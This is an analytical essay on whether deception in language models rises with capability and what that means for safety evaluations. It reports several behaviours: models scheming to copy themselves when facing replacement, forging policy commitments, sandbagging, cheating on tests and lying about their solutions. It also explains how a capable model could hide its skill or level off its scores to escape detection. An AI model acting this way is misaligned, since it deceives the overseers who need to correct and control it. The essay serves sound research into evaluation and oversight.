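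In the other experiment, players took part in a spy game in a Warsaw park, and an interrogator then questioned them about it. They could earn about €3 by telling the truth or about €60 by concealing what had happened. The interrogator already knew some of the answers, so the players also had to work out when they could safely lie.

Among the 102 people with complete data, those who scored higher for fluid intelligence were more likely to choose lying, especially if they were extraverts. Suppose that somebody who is average in every respect has a 50% chance of choosing to lie. The results then imply the following chances for people one standard deviation above or below the average, which puts them roughly in the top or bottom sixth:

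| | Lower intelligence | Higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 39% | 52% |
| Extraverts | 31% | 76% |

Agreeableness had about as large an effect as intelligence, in the opposite direction. The measures of executive function had no clear effect. Sarzyńska and colleagues report very precise estimates, but 102 yes-or-no outcomes are too few to support that precision. By the usual formula, the margins of error should be nearly three times as wide. With margins that wide, the effect of intelligence would still be distinguishable from zero, but the difference between introverts and extraverts could be due to chance.

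The more intelligent participants may have lied more just because they were quicker to see that lying was the better strategy, not because they were fonder of it. Lying paid 20 times as much as honesty in the spy game and produced smileys on the dates. Sarzyńska and colleagues offer this as one explanation. If it is right, how often someone lies depends partly on how well they understand the game. The same ambiguity affects most comparisons between language models.

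### Whether more capable models deceive more often

The best-known evidence that they do is Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, from June 2025. Apollo Research repeated its scheming tests from December 2024 on newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In one of these tests, a model discovers that a successor will replace it and has a chance to copy itself to another server. The tests came with different amounts of encouragement:

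- With a strong nudge, the prompt gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered.
- With no nudge, the prompt only gave it the goal.
- One test also had a version with no goal at all. In it, a model could sandbag, which means deliberately scoring below its ability, so that its developers would not remove that ability.

More capable models schemed more often on average, both with the nudge and without it. But some newer models schemed significantly more than their predecessors on some tests and significantly less on others. The schemes also became more elaborate. An early version of Claude Opus 4 forged a legal commitment to its preferred animal welfare policy, with signatures from regulators and shareholders, and wrote a script to keep restoring the policy after the model's removal. The script would probably have failed because the model had misconfigured part of it.

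Apollo Research intended the strong nudge to override a model's own inclinations, so that the test would measure only capacity. It now thinks the results mix capacity and willingness. Any scheming shows that a model can work out that scheming would help. But a model that schemes 70% of the time is not necessarily better at it than one that schemes 30%, because the whole difference could come from willingness. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* also reports that tests of the abilities scheming draws on had limited power to predict how models did on the scheming tests.

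Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested whether models lie when the prompt does not mention deception. They published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Eight models played Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same option and the other wins if they choose differently. The model chose A or B and sent its opponent a message in its own words before the opponent chose. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the option the model had not chosen.

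In one variation, the opponent had already chosen before the message arrived, so a lie could not help. In another, the prompt included a reminder that lying is morally wrong. The table gives the number of lies in 144 rounds and each model's score on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

| Model | MATH score | Lies in the ordinary game | Lies when too late to help | Lies after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
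| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 40.9% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixtral 8x7b | 28.4% | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 52.9% | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 61.0% | 32 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.5% | 41 | 13 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No comparable score | 41 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.4% | 71 | 25 | 58 |

In Taylor and Bergen's study, five of the eight models lied significantly less when the lie came too late to matter, so they weren't just confusing their options. The evidence linking lying to capability is much weaker. The researchers compared the ordinary game with three conditions that made lying less tempting, and checked whether models with higher MATH scores showed a larger increase in lying in the ordinary game. Only the comparison with Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating, gave a significant correlation (0.81, p = 0.028).

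That correlation is based on seven models, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and without Claude Opus it drops to 0.62. It also measures how much more a model lied when lying could benefit it, not how much it lied overall. The number of lies in the ordinary game has a correlation of only 0.54 with the MATH scores, which could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet lied nearly twice as often as GPT-4 Turbo despite a much lower score.

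### Understanding the game

GPT-3.5 Turbo told no lies, perhaps because it was honest or perhaps because it did not recognize that lying could help. Taylor and Bergen suggest that smaller models may fail to recognize this. If so, the rate of lying is how often a model recognizes that a lie would help, multiplied by how often it lies when it does.

Suppose two models play a game in which they can send their opponent false messages. The weak model understands what its opponent would do if it believed the message in 30% of rounds, the strong model does in 90%, and both lie in 40% of the rounds they understand. The weak model will lie in 12% of all rounds and the strong one in 36%, although they are equally willing to lie. Researchers could control for this difference in understanding by asking each model what its opponent would do if it believed the message, and comparing only the rounds in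 which the model answers correctly.

Lying more often is not a sign of better play. If an opponent knew that a model always lied in Matching Pennies, it would assume the opposite of every message. An ideal player's messages therefore reveal nothing about its choice, which means they are false half the time. Llama 3 lied in 49% of its rounds, but a model that ignored its own choice when writing the message would also lie about half the time. The better evidence that Llama 3 understood the game is that its rate of lying fell to 17% when lying could not help.

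A lack of ability can also make a model seem more deceptive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gave models harmless questions of increasing difficulty, with no pressure or instruction to deceive. Deceptive behaviour appeared at a difficulty setting of 5 in weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini, and only at 20 in stronger ones such as o4-mini. A struggling model gives more false answers of every kind, so it is hard to be sure that a test has counted only the deceptive ones.

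MASK, the honesty benchmark that Ren and colleagues released in 2025, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when there is no pressure. A model that is wrong about a fact will give the same wrong answer both times, so MASK does not count that answer as a lie.

Refusals cause the opposite problem by making capable models look worse at deceiving. In *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024), models wrote misleading explanations to get other models to choose wrong answers. More capable models succeeded less often, with a correlation of −0.87 between capability and success. But GPT-3.5 refused 15.8% of the requests, about three times as often as the Llama 2 models did. Excluding refusals weakened the correlation to −0.46, with a wide margin of error. All of these models are now long out of date.

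### How training changes the rate

Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the version that Anthropic released. The released version schemed about half as often as the early one without the strong nudge, but there was no significant difference with it. This is consistent with the later training having made the model less willing to scheme but no less able to. Even so, the released version schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so the training had not cancelled out whatever made Opus 4 scheme more.

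In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an attempt to train models not to scheme using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) says the researchers trained o3 and o4-mini and tested them in separate environments, so the models could not do well just by remembering what to do in each situation. The training sharply reduced covert actions. However, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* warns that the results depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning, and that researchers are not prepared for models that recognise tests but reason in ways nobody can read.

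Most of the figures from 2026 concern cheating. Cheating is deceptive only if the model conceals the forbidden shortcut or presents the result as a genuine solution, which models often do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports on exercises in which models had to find a hidden code by hacking into a simulated system. The rules limited which systems they could attack. All five models sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer running the test.

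*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports how often each model cheated over 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The three OpenAI rates are too close together to rank. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of a model's training largely determine how much it cheats. Its figures are lower limits, because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Models often described what they had done as allowed, so some of the cheating may have been an innocent misunderstanding of the rules.

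Some newer models cheat much less. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to changes throughout training. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published an independent comparison of models in 25 scenarios where they could game the scoring. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

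A model's cheating rate can vary greatly between tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the environments. In the few cases that the automatic grader reported there, the model had lied about its solutions, claiming to use numbers slightly different from those in its code. Peralice at first suspected that these reports were grader errors.

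In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a test of behaviour. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53% of runs respectively. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they suggest that Fable 5.2's low rate may be partly due to recognising tests.

### Rates under pressure

Critics object that researchers often produce high rates of deception by giving models a goal or putting them under pressure. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using 1,532 professional tasks written in two versions with the same facts. The neutral version contained only routine requirements, and the other added one of four inducements: a threat such as replacement, a reward, a gap in the checks on the model's work, or a conflict between goals. Another model, Claude Fable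 5, judged whether the tested model had misrepresented what it knew.

The inducements increased deception in all nine models that Xu and colleagues tested. The effect was largest in long tasks, where a model had to keep its reports accurate as new facts arrived. There, the average rate rose from 31% to 87%. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Neutral version | With an inducement |
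|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

A model's neutral rate poorly predicted its rate under an inducement. Across all nine models, the two rates on the long tasks correlated at only about 0.3, which is compatible with no relationship. Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest neutral rate but the highest rate under an inducement.

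Some of the inducements come close to instructions. In one example, an agent finds evidence against the original conclusion of a claim assessment, but its department requires it to preserve that conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that hides the evidence misleads somebody, but it also does roughly what the department wanted.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) separately varied influences such as goals, pressure and hints in 400 scenarios. A long-term goal, such as self-preservation, increased scheming more than any other influence. Pressure often led models to consider scheming without going through with it. Models sometimes schemed even without a goal, pressure or hints, but the rates are inflated because the study kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already schemed.

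The results with hints show how hard it can be to separate ability from willingness. Qwen models schemed in nearly every scenario after a light hint, whereas OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. A detailed hint provides both instruction and encouragement, and the OpenAI models may have needed either one.

Shkolnikov suggests that deception rates could be rising without models developing goals of their own. As models learn from more text, they see more examples of people using deception to achieve their aims, so they should get better at deceiving for whatever goal a prompt supplies. This could explain much of the trend Apollo Research found with its strong nudge, but not the sandbagging that occurred when the prompt supplied no goal.

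Researchers who build these tests partly agree with the critics. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, a researcher on a study in which models resorted to blackmail, describes closing off a model's other options until the harmful one is the best one left. But Lynch adds that the models could always have accepted being replaced. Anthropic describes its simulations from the summer of 2026 as an active search for misbehaviour under controlled conditions. Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, but not how common it is in everyday use.

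Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of dangerous abilities and tendencies in AI systems. They rated strategic deception "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their main doubt was whether the models had pursued a goal or only followed a pattern suggested by the artificial prompts. They rated none of the studies highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and the reviewers accept that it may include too many striking results because they chose studies partly for their influence.

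The critics are right that rates from such tests do not predict how often a model will deceive people in ordinary use. A test can predict that only if it does not give the model a motive to deceive. Google DeepMind takes this approach in *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, where Gemini works as a coding agent and researchers watch whether it takes opportunities to undermine its own safeguards. But the criticism is much weaker against high rates as evidence of capacity, because a test of what a model can do has to give it a reason to try.

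### What high and low rates show about capacity

A high rate of deception shows that a model can produce at least the kind of deception the test required, which may take little skill. Xu and colleagues, for example, describe an agent that claims to have downloaded a file after the system has reported that the file does not exist. Very weak models can make false claims like this, so even frequent ones are almost no evidence of general capability.

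A model that rarely or never lies may still be able to lie. In Taylor and Bergen's ordinary game, GPT-4 Turbo lied in 16% of rounds, but it never lied after a one-sentence reminder that lying is wrong, and the reminder cannot have removed its ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo's record of no lies in 144 rounds therefore doesn't show that it was unable to lie. That record would nearly prove inability if every model that could lie did so in 16% of rounds, because the chance of such a model getting through 144 rounds without a lie would be less than one in a billion.

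A low deception rate is good evidence of inability only if it stays low when the model has a goal that lying would serve, is allowed to lie and clearly understands the situation. Grok 4.5's 3% rate on the neutral tasks is therefore not good evidence of inability, since it rose to nearly 100% with an inducement.

Ranking models by their deception rates can also put them in the wrong order of capability. With Gray Swan's figures, this ranking would place Gemini 3.8 Flash far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the strongest models available. If developers work hardest on making their best models honest, the most capable models could have the lowest rates.

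The details of a single deception can be more informative than how often a model deceives. The lies that peralice caught Fable 5.2 telling were rare, but they were subtle enough that a person checking the transcripts at first believed the model over the grader. They are better evidence of skill than many false claims about a missing file would be.

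## Should evaluations count deception as a capability signal?

A developer who gives a model a motive and permission to lie, then tests how well it deceives, could use the score in three ways. The developer could include it in an overall measure of the model's capability. A low score could support the argument that the model deceives too poorly to carry out a dangerous scheme. A high score could be a reason to distrust the model's other test results, because a model that deceives well may fail some tests on purpose.

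### Deception in a general capability score

Most capability benchmarks consist of questions with right answers, so they may not show whether a model can act on what it knows about other people. Several models in the experiment by Slater and colleagues were much better at answering questions about characters' beliefs than at changing those beliefs, so a score based on questions alone would have overrated their social skill. A deception test requires skill at influencing people, which is also useful in jobs such as sales and management.

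Honest tasks exercise most of the same skills as deception. A tutor whose pupil thinks that heavy objects fall faster has to notice the false belief and plan a way to change it, often without giving the answer away. Some honest tasks even require concealment, as when an agent buying a house for a client has to keep the client's top price secret without lying about it.

A deception test may also add little information, since general capability already predicts how convincingly a model fakes answers to harmful requests. This objection isn't decisive, because it applies to many ordinary tests too. Algebra and geometry scores are also correlated, and a good index averages many tests that each measure general capability imperfectly.

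A more serious problem is that counting deception would give developers bad incentives. Suppose a model averages 80 across eleven tests, scoring 80 on each of ten ordinary tests and 80 on a deception test. If its developer then trains it to refuse to deceive anyone, its deception score drops to 0 and its average falls to 73, although it has lost none of its abilities. The people who run the index could leave refusals out of the average, but a rival company could still raise its ranking by training its model to lie better. It seems wiser to measure social reasoning with tasks that don't require the model to deceive, and to report deception separately.

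### A ceiling on scheming

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for using such tests as a ceiling. Developers find it hard to establish what a model wants. They may not need to if the model lacks the abilities it would need to do serious damage. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the argument to a particular model:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm mainly by sabotaging code, research or decisions.
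2. To do so it would need at least basic situational awareness, so that it could work out what its position allows, and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
3. The model fails most tests of these two abilities.
4. It is therefore very unlikely to cause severe harm in these ways, whatever its goals.

In the stealth tests, the model must achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it plays a customer support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible while following certain rules. Breaking the rules saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them, so the best strategy is to work out how the checks operate and cheat between them. In one of the situational awareness tests, a configuration file limits how much text the model can write at a time, and the task requires more. The model can succeed only by noticing the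 limit and editing the file.

Gemini 3 Pro solved one of the four stealth challenges and three of the eleven on situational awareness, and did about as well overall as the Gemini 2.5 models. Outside testers also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google accepted that this could occasionally affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. Its low scores on the tests of capacity therefore made a worrying propensity seem tolerable.

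This kind of ceiling has an advantage over many others, because a saboteur who fails is likely to be caught. Suppose a plan has five steps and the model has a 70% chance of getting through each one unnoticed. It completes the plan 17% of the time (0.7⁵) and is noticed the other 83%. But the ceiling can disappear quickly. If the model improves to 95% per step, it completes the plan 77% of the time.

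The second step of the argument is the most open to doubt. The stealth a model needs depends on who reviews its work. Sabotage that an expert reviewer would spot may get past someone who skims a thousand lines of code, so the required skill falls as people hand over more work than they can check. Google called the tests exploratory and set no explicit rule for which results would make a model too risky to release.

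Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that Claude Mythos 5 and another model released in 2026 are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A year earlier, its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* had claimed "weak deception capabilities on complex tasks". A model with moderate skill at concealment would fit the newer claim but not the older one. In the 2026 report, Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that its models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale.

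The inability claim is only one part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic also argues that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage. However, it rates the safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive, undiscovered misalignment, which is when a mistake about the model's covert abilities would matter most.

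Upper limits on other capabilities are also becoming harder to establish. Until early 2026, Anthropic had to make a full case about misalignment only for models that crossed a threshold for AI research ability. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

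### What a low score can mean

A ceiling based on low scores in deception tests is only as reliable as those scores. A model may score low because it cannot deceive, but also because it refuses to, because the testers did not elicit its full ability, or because it is sandbagging.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 models can deceive, and that the 50 that can't always score low. If 60% of the models that can deceive also score low, a model with a low score still has a 38% chance (30 out of 80) of being able to deceive, so the score is weak reassurance. If better testing cuts the 60% to 10%, that chance falls to 9% (5 out of 55), and a low score becomes fairly strong reassurance.

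Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. It includes trying different prompts, letting the model reason in writing, giving it tools and counting its best attempt out of many. Even basic steps are easy to leave out. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its safety evaluations had not used written reasoning or taken the best of several attempts. Google let Gemini 3 Pro attempt the stealth and situational awareness challenges 50 times, with software that prompted it to reason and reflect.

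Repeating a poor test helps only if the model fails for different reasons each time. If four tests each had an independent 60% chance of missing the capacity for deception, four low scores would reduce the chance that the model can deceive from 50% to 11%. If the model is sandbagging, it will fail all four for the same reason, so the first low score reduces the chance to 38% and further tests don't lower it.

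Some alignment researchers go further and argue that a low deception score can be a bad sign. Abilities rarely get worse as models get larger, so if deception scores rise from small to medium-sized models and then fall in the largest, the natural explanation is that the largest models have become good enough to hide what they can do.

Critics reply that a high score would be evidence of deceptive capacity, and that a test cannot raise the probability of the same thing whatever the result. The second point is correct, because the probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a high score would raise the probability of deceptive capacity, a low score must lower it.

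Both sides can be right if they are talking about different things. Suppose 30 of the 50 models capable of strategic deception are crude deceivers, most of which give themselves away, and the other 20 are skilled deceivers that always hide their ability.

| | Out of 100 models | Score low | Share of all low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot deceive | 50 | 50 | 62.5% |
| Crude deceivers | 30 | 10 | 12.5% |
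| Skilled deceivers | 20 | 20 | 25% |

As before, a low score reduces the chance that the model can deceive at all from 50% to 38%. But the chance that it is a skilled deceiver, the most dangerous kind, rises from 20% to 25%, because most crude deceivers would have scored high. A high score would reduce that chance to zero.

A drop in scores is a good reason to investigate, but it would be a mistake to assume that the model is hiding something, because falling scores have had several innocent explanations. Larger models did worse in Mirakhor's games of Among Us, apparently because they had to deceive better detectives. Refusals explained part of the decline in the 2024 experiment on misleading explanations. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on one stealth challenge, and Google looked for sandbagging and found none.

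Researchers can investigate by impairing the model slightly, for instance by adding random noise to its parameters. A weak model's score should fall or stay the same, but a model that is only just able to hide its skill may lose that ability before it loses the skill, in which case its score should rise. This works best on models that can barely hide their skill, so researchers need to test a range of sizes.

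A skilled enough model could defeat this approach too. If it knows that people find falling scores suspicious, it can let its scores level off instead. Above some level of deceptive skill, then, behaviour on tests alone cannot show that a model is safe, and developers need other evidence, such as measurements of its internal activity. Nobody has established where that level is. Testing many smaller models first at least shows whether the skill was growing before any of them could have hidden it.

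### Sandbagging on other tests

If a model can deceive its testers, its low scores on unrelated tests become less reliable. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and initially puts the chance at 50%. A model that has the knowledge and tries its best fails the test only 5% of the time, so a fail reduces the chance to about 5%. A separate test then shows that the model could sandbag convincingly, and the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it would. A model with the knowledge would now fail 24% of the time: 20% on purpose, and 5% of the remaining 80% by accident. A fail therefore leaves a 19% chance that the model has the knowledge, about four times as much as before.

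Deception affects high scores less than low ones. A model can score low by pretending not to know how to solve a problem, but to score high it has to solve the problem or, in some cases, cheat.

Interpreting a failed capability test requires an estimate of the model's propensity to sandbag as well as its capacity to do so. If developers could be sure that the model would never sandbag, its ability to do so wouldn't change what the failure means. But they often have to decide without that certainty, so a demonstrated ability to sandbag is a good reason to demand better elicitation or a wider margin of safety. A low deception score doesn't justify relaxing these precautions, because a model that sandbags on a biology test may sandbag on the deception test too.

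Google checked Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts for sandbagging, automatically in every risk area and by hand in some. It found no examples, but in several transcripts the model recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one challenge, the model had a calculator that gave wrong answers. It reasoned that in such environments one usually sticks to the tool provided, because a later check might depend on it. A model that reasons this way may lose marks because it guesses wrongly what the testers want, without any wish to hide its ability.

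Researchers have less experience testing for sandbagging than for ordinary falsehoods. Shi and colleagues found that few benchmarks check whether models describe their own abilities truthfully, even though models often misdescribe them. One of the better methods is to compare a model's results when a high score would help it with its results when a high score would harm it, because a lack of ability should lower both equally.

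### Models that suspect a test

A model has to recognise a test in order to sandbag only when it matters. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that this awareness can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness is especially troublesome when combined with deceptive ability, because a model with both may appear harmless in testing and behave differently after release. More capable models may also be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

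Models' awareness of being evaluated has increased quickly. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a precise trend, and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. Still, testers can no longer assume that a leading model believes their scenarios are real.

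Hobbhahn reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and fewer when researchers increased it. Low rates of deception in tests are therefore partly due to models' awareness that they are being tested.

A rate of 96% also leaves very little data on how a model behaves when it suspects nothing. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and never see the model deceive anyone. If the model believed every scenario was real, the testers could be fairly confident that it deceives in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. If it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 remain, and a model that deceives 7% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of deceiving no one in those 40. The 40 scenarios may also be unusual in some way that kept the model from becoming suspicious.

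This problem mainly affects tests of propensity. When testers openly ask a model to deceive as well as it can, knowing that it is being tested doesn't hurt its performance unless it has a reason to sandbag. Recognising a test is also evidence of one of the abilities in the ceiling argument, since the model has to work out its own situation. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for situational awareness "weakly implausible", but they covered only older models, and no other rating in their review depended as much on the scoring method. Their rating looks out of date given the newer figures.

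More realistic tests would help, but they can only be so realistic. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers cannot create the conditions in which a model might really use its most dangerous abilities. For example, researchers cannot let a model sabotage a working power station to see whether it would.

### What current rules ask for

AI companies have written frameworks that set out which abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) considers capacity before propensity. It sets a level for stealth and situational awareness at which Google could no longer rule out that a model might significantly undermine human control. Google treats a model that reaches none of the framework's levels as an acceptable risk, on the grounds that it lacks the abilities needed for serious harm. If a model does reach the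 stealth and situational awareness level, Google may still accept the risk because the safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the harmful propensities.

Testing capability before propensity makes sense if low capability scores are trustworthy. If a model scores low because of poor elicitation or sandbagging, Google's rules would not require the propensity assessment that might have revealed the problem. Google can still do one, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro through outside testers.

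Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) covers both capacity and propensity. One threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and "subterfuge". For these systems, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that raises the odds of a catastrophe. At first the argument may rest mostly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should probably combine several things, including evidence that models cannot commit sabotage unnoticed and that they lack the propensity to deceive.

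Anthropic also warns that systems capable of automating AI research might do much of the work behind risk assessments, so developers should consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence. This concern is close to the argument about sandbagging. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them regardless of what its competitors do. It does commit to publishing reports on its models' capabilities and propensities.

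OpenAI is less definite about where deception belongs. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, separates "Tracked Categories" from "Research Categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that the tracked categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, for which OpenAI has established safeguards. Sandbagging is a research category, along with autonomous replication and getting around safety mechanisms, because OpenAI does not yet understand these risks well enough or lacks good tests for them. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

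OpenAI is changing its approach. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test, the company paused its largest planned training run of that kind and began preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also announced that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This requirement concerns propensity, and it applies long before anyone decides whether to release a model.

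The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides companies in complying with the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies must assess and mitigate, as Uuk and colleagues explain. Deception contributes to this risk only if a model is both able and inclined to deceive the people overseeing it, so an assessment of only one would be incomplete. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to prioritize testing how models behave over asking models about themselves. They also recommend realistic test environments and monitoring after release, but warn that monitoring may miss the most serious incidents or detect them too late for recovery.

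## What happens when deception is selected for

Developers use test results to decide which models to keep, how to train them further and when to release them. These decisions can change how well later models deceive in three ways. A developer may reward successful deception directly. It may select models for general capability and get deceptive skill as well. Or it may remove the models it catches deceiving, which leaves the ones it misses.

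### Training on games that reward deception

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf are convenient for training social skills because the rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the conversations. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained three sizes of Qwen3 on three such games. Each model first imitated winning turns by stronger models. It then played about 50,000 games against Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and received a reward for winning. The researchers tested the models on these games and on three others kept out of training.

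| Model | Training games won, before | Training games won, after | Other games won, before | Other games won, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29% | 81% | 20% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 81% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 82% | 46% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini, without this training | 64% | – | 56% | – |

Before the training, larger models won more often. Afterwards, all three models won about 81% of the training games, well ahead of GPT-5-mini, so a win in those games was no longer evidence of a larger model. The other games still separated the smallest model from the rest. Similarly, coaching children to win the sticker game would make it useless as a test of theory of mind.

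These win rates combine two skills, because each model played half its test games on the hidden side, which has to deceive, and half on the majority side, which has to find the hidden players. When the 4B model learned from rewards, its win rate on the hidden side rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma. Against an opponent it hadn't faced in training, that rate was 37.5% both before and after, so the model had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular. Its skill at finding hidden players did carry over to the new opponent, against which its majority-side win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2%.

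He and colleagues also tested whether the habit of deceiving spread beyond games. They used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. As the model learned from rewards, the share of conversations with an outright falsehood fell from 47% to 31%. But the share with a partial lie, in which the model concealed something or equivocated, rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful answers did not detectably change. In the games, too, the model told fewer known falsehoods, but it more often accused players it knew to be innocent, making accusations the other players could not disprove from the game record.

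So the training changed how the model deceived people outside the games, but not how often. A test that counted only false statements would have recorded a large gain in honesty, and most of the honesty benchmarks Shi and colleagues surveyed do not test for omissions. It is unclear which part of the training caused the change, because the model practised on both sides. Training a model only on the majority side would help to settle this.

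Rewarding wins does not always teach a model to deceive, or even to play well. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss in six games. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training, then fell to about 0.38. A win depends on many things besides the model's own words, so the result gives the model little information about which of its words helped. He and colleagues may have had more success because their models had first imitated winners.

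More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model for identifying each player's hidden team in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 0.55 to 0.78. Models could also learn to steer other players' votes when rewarded specifically for that, though less reliably. Developers can therefore reward a model for reading people well without also rewarding it for misleading them.

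### Getting deceptive skill as a by-product

Most developers do not reward deception on purpose. They select for general capability, and any skill that correlates with general capability tends to rise with it. If both are measured in standard deviations, and the relationship between them is roughly a straight line, then

expected gain in deception = correlation × selection advantage.

The selection advantage is how far the chosen model is above average on the ability the developer selects for. If a developer trains 10 models and keeps the best on a general benchmark, that model will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between the benchmark and deceptive skill is 0.6, the model's expected deceptive skill is 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 standard deviations above the mean. A model at that level deceives better than about 82% of models, although nobody tested it for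 deception. About one time in seven, the chosen model would still be a below-average deceiver.

Choosing the best of 100 models instead of 10 would raise the expected gain to 1.5, but only if the correlation holds among the models the developer is choosing from. A correlation found across models from different companies may be much weaker among ten versions of the same model, just as a pattern across primate species need not hold among macaques. The correlation also depends on the kind of deception. More capable models write more convincing fake answers to harmful requests, but there was no sign that they were better at lowering suspicion in Among Us.

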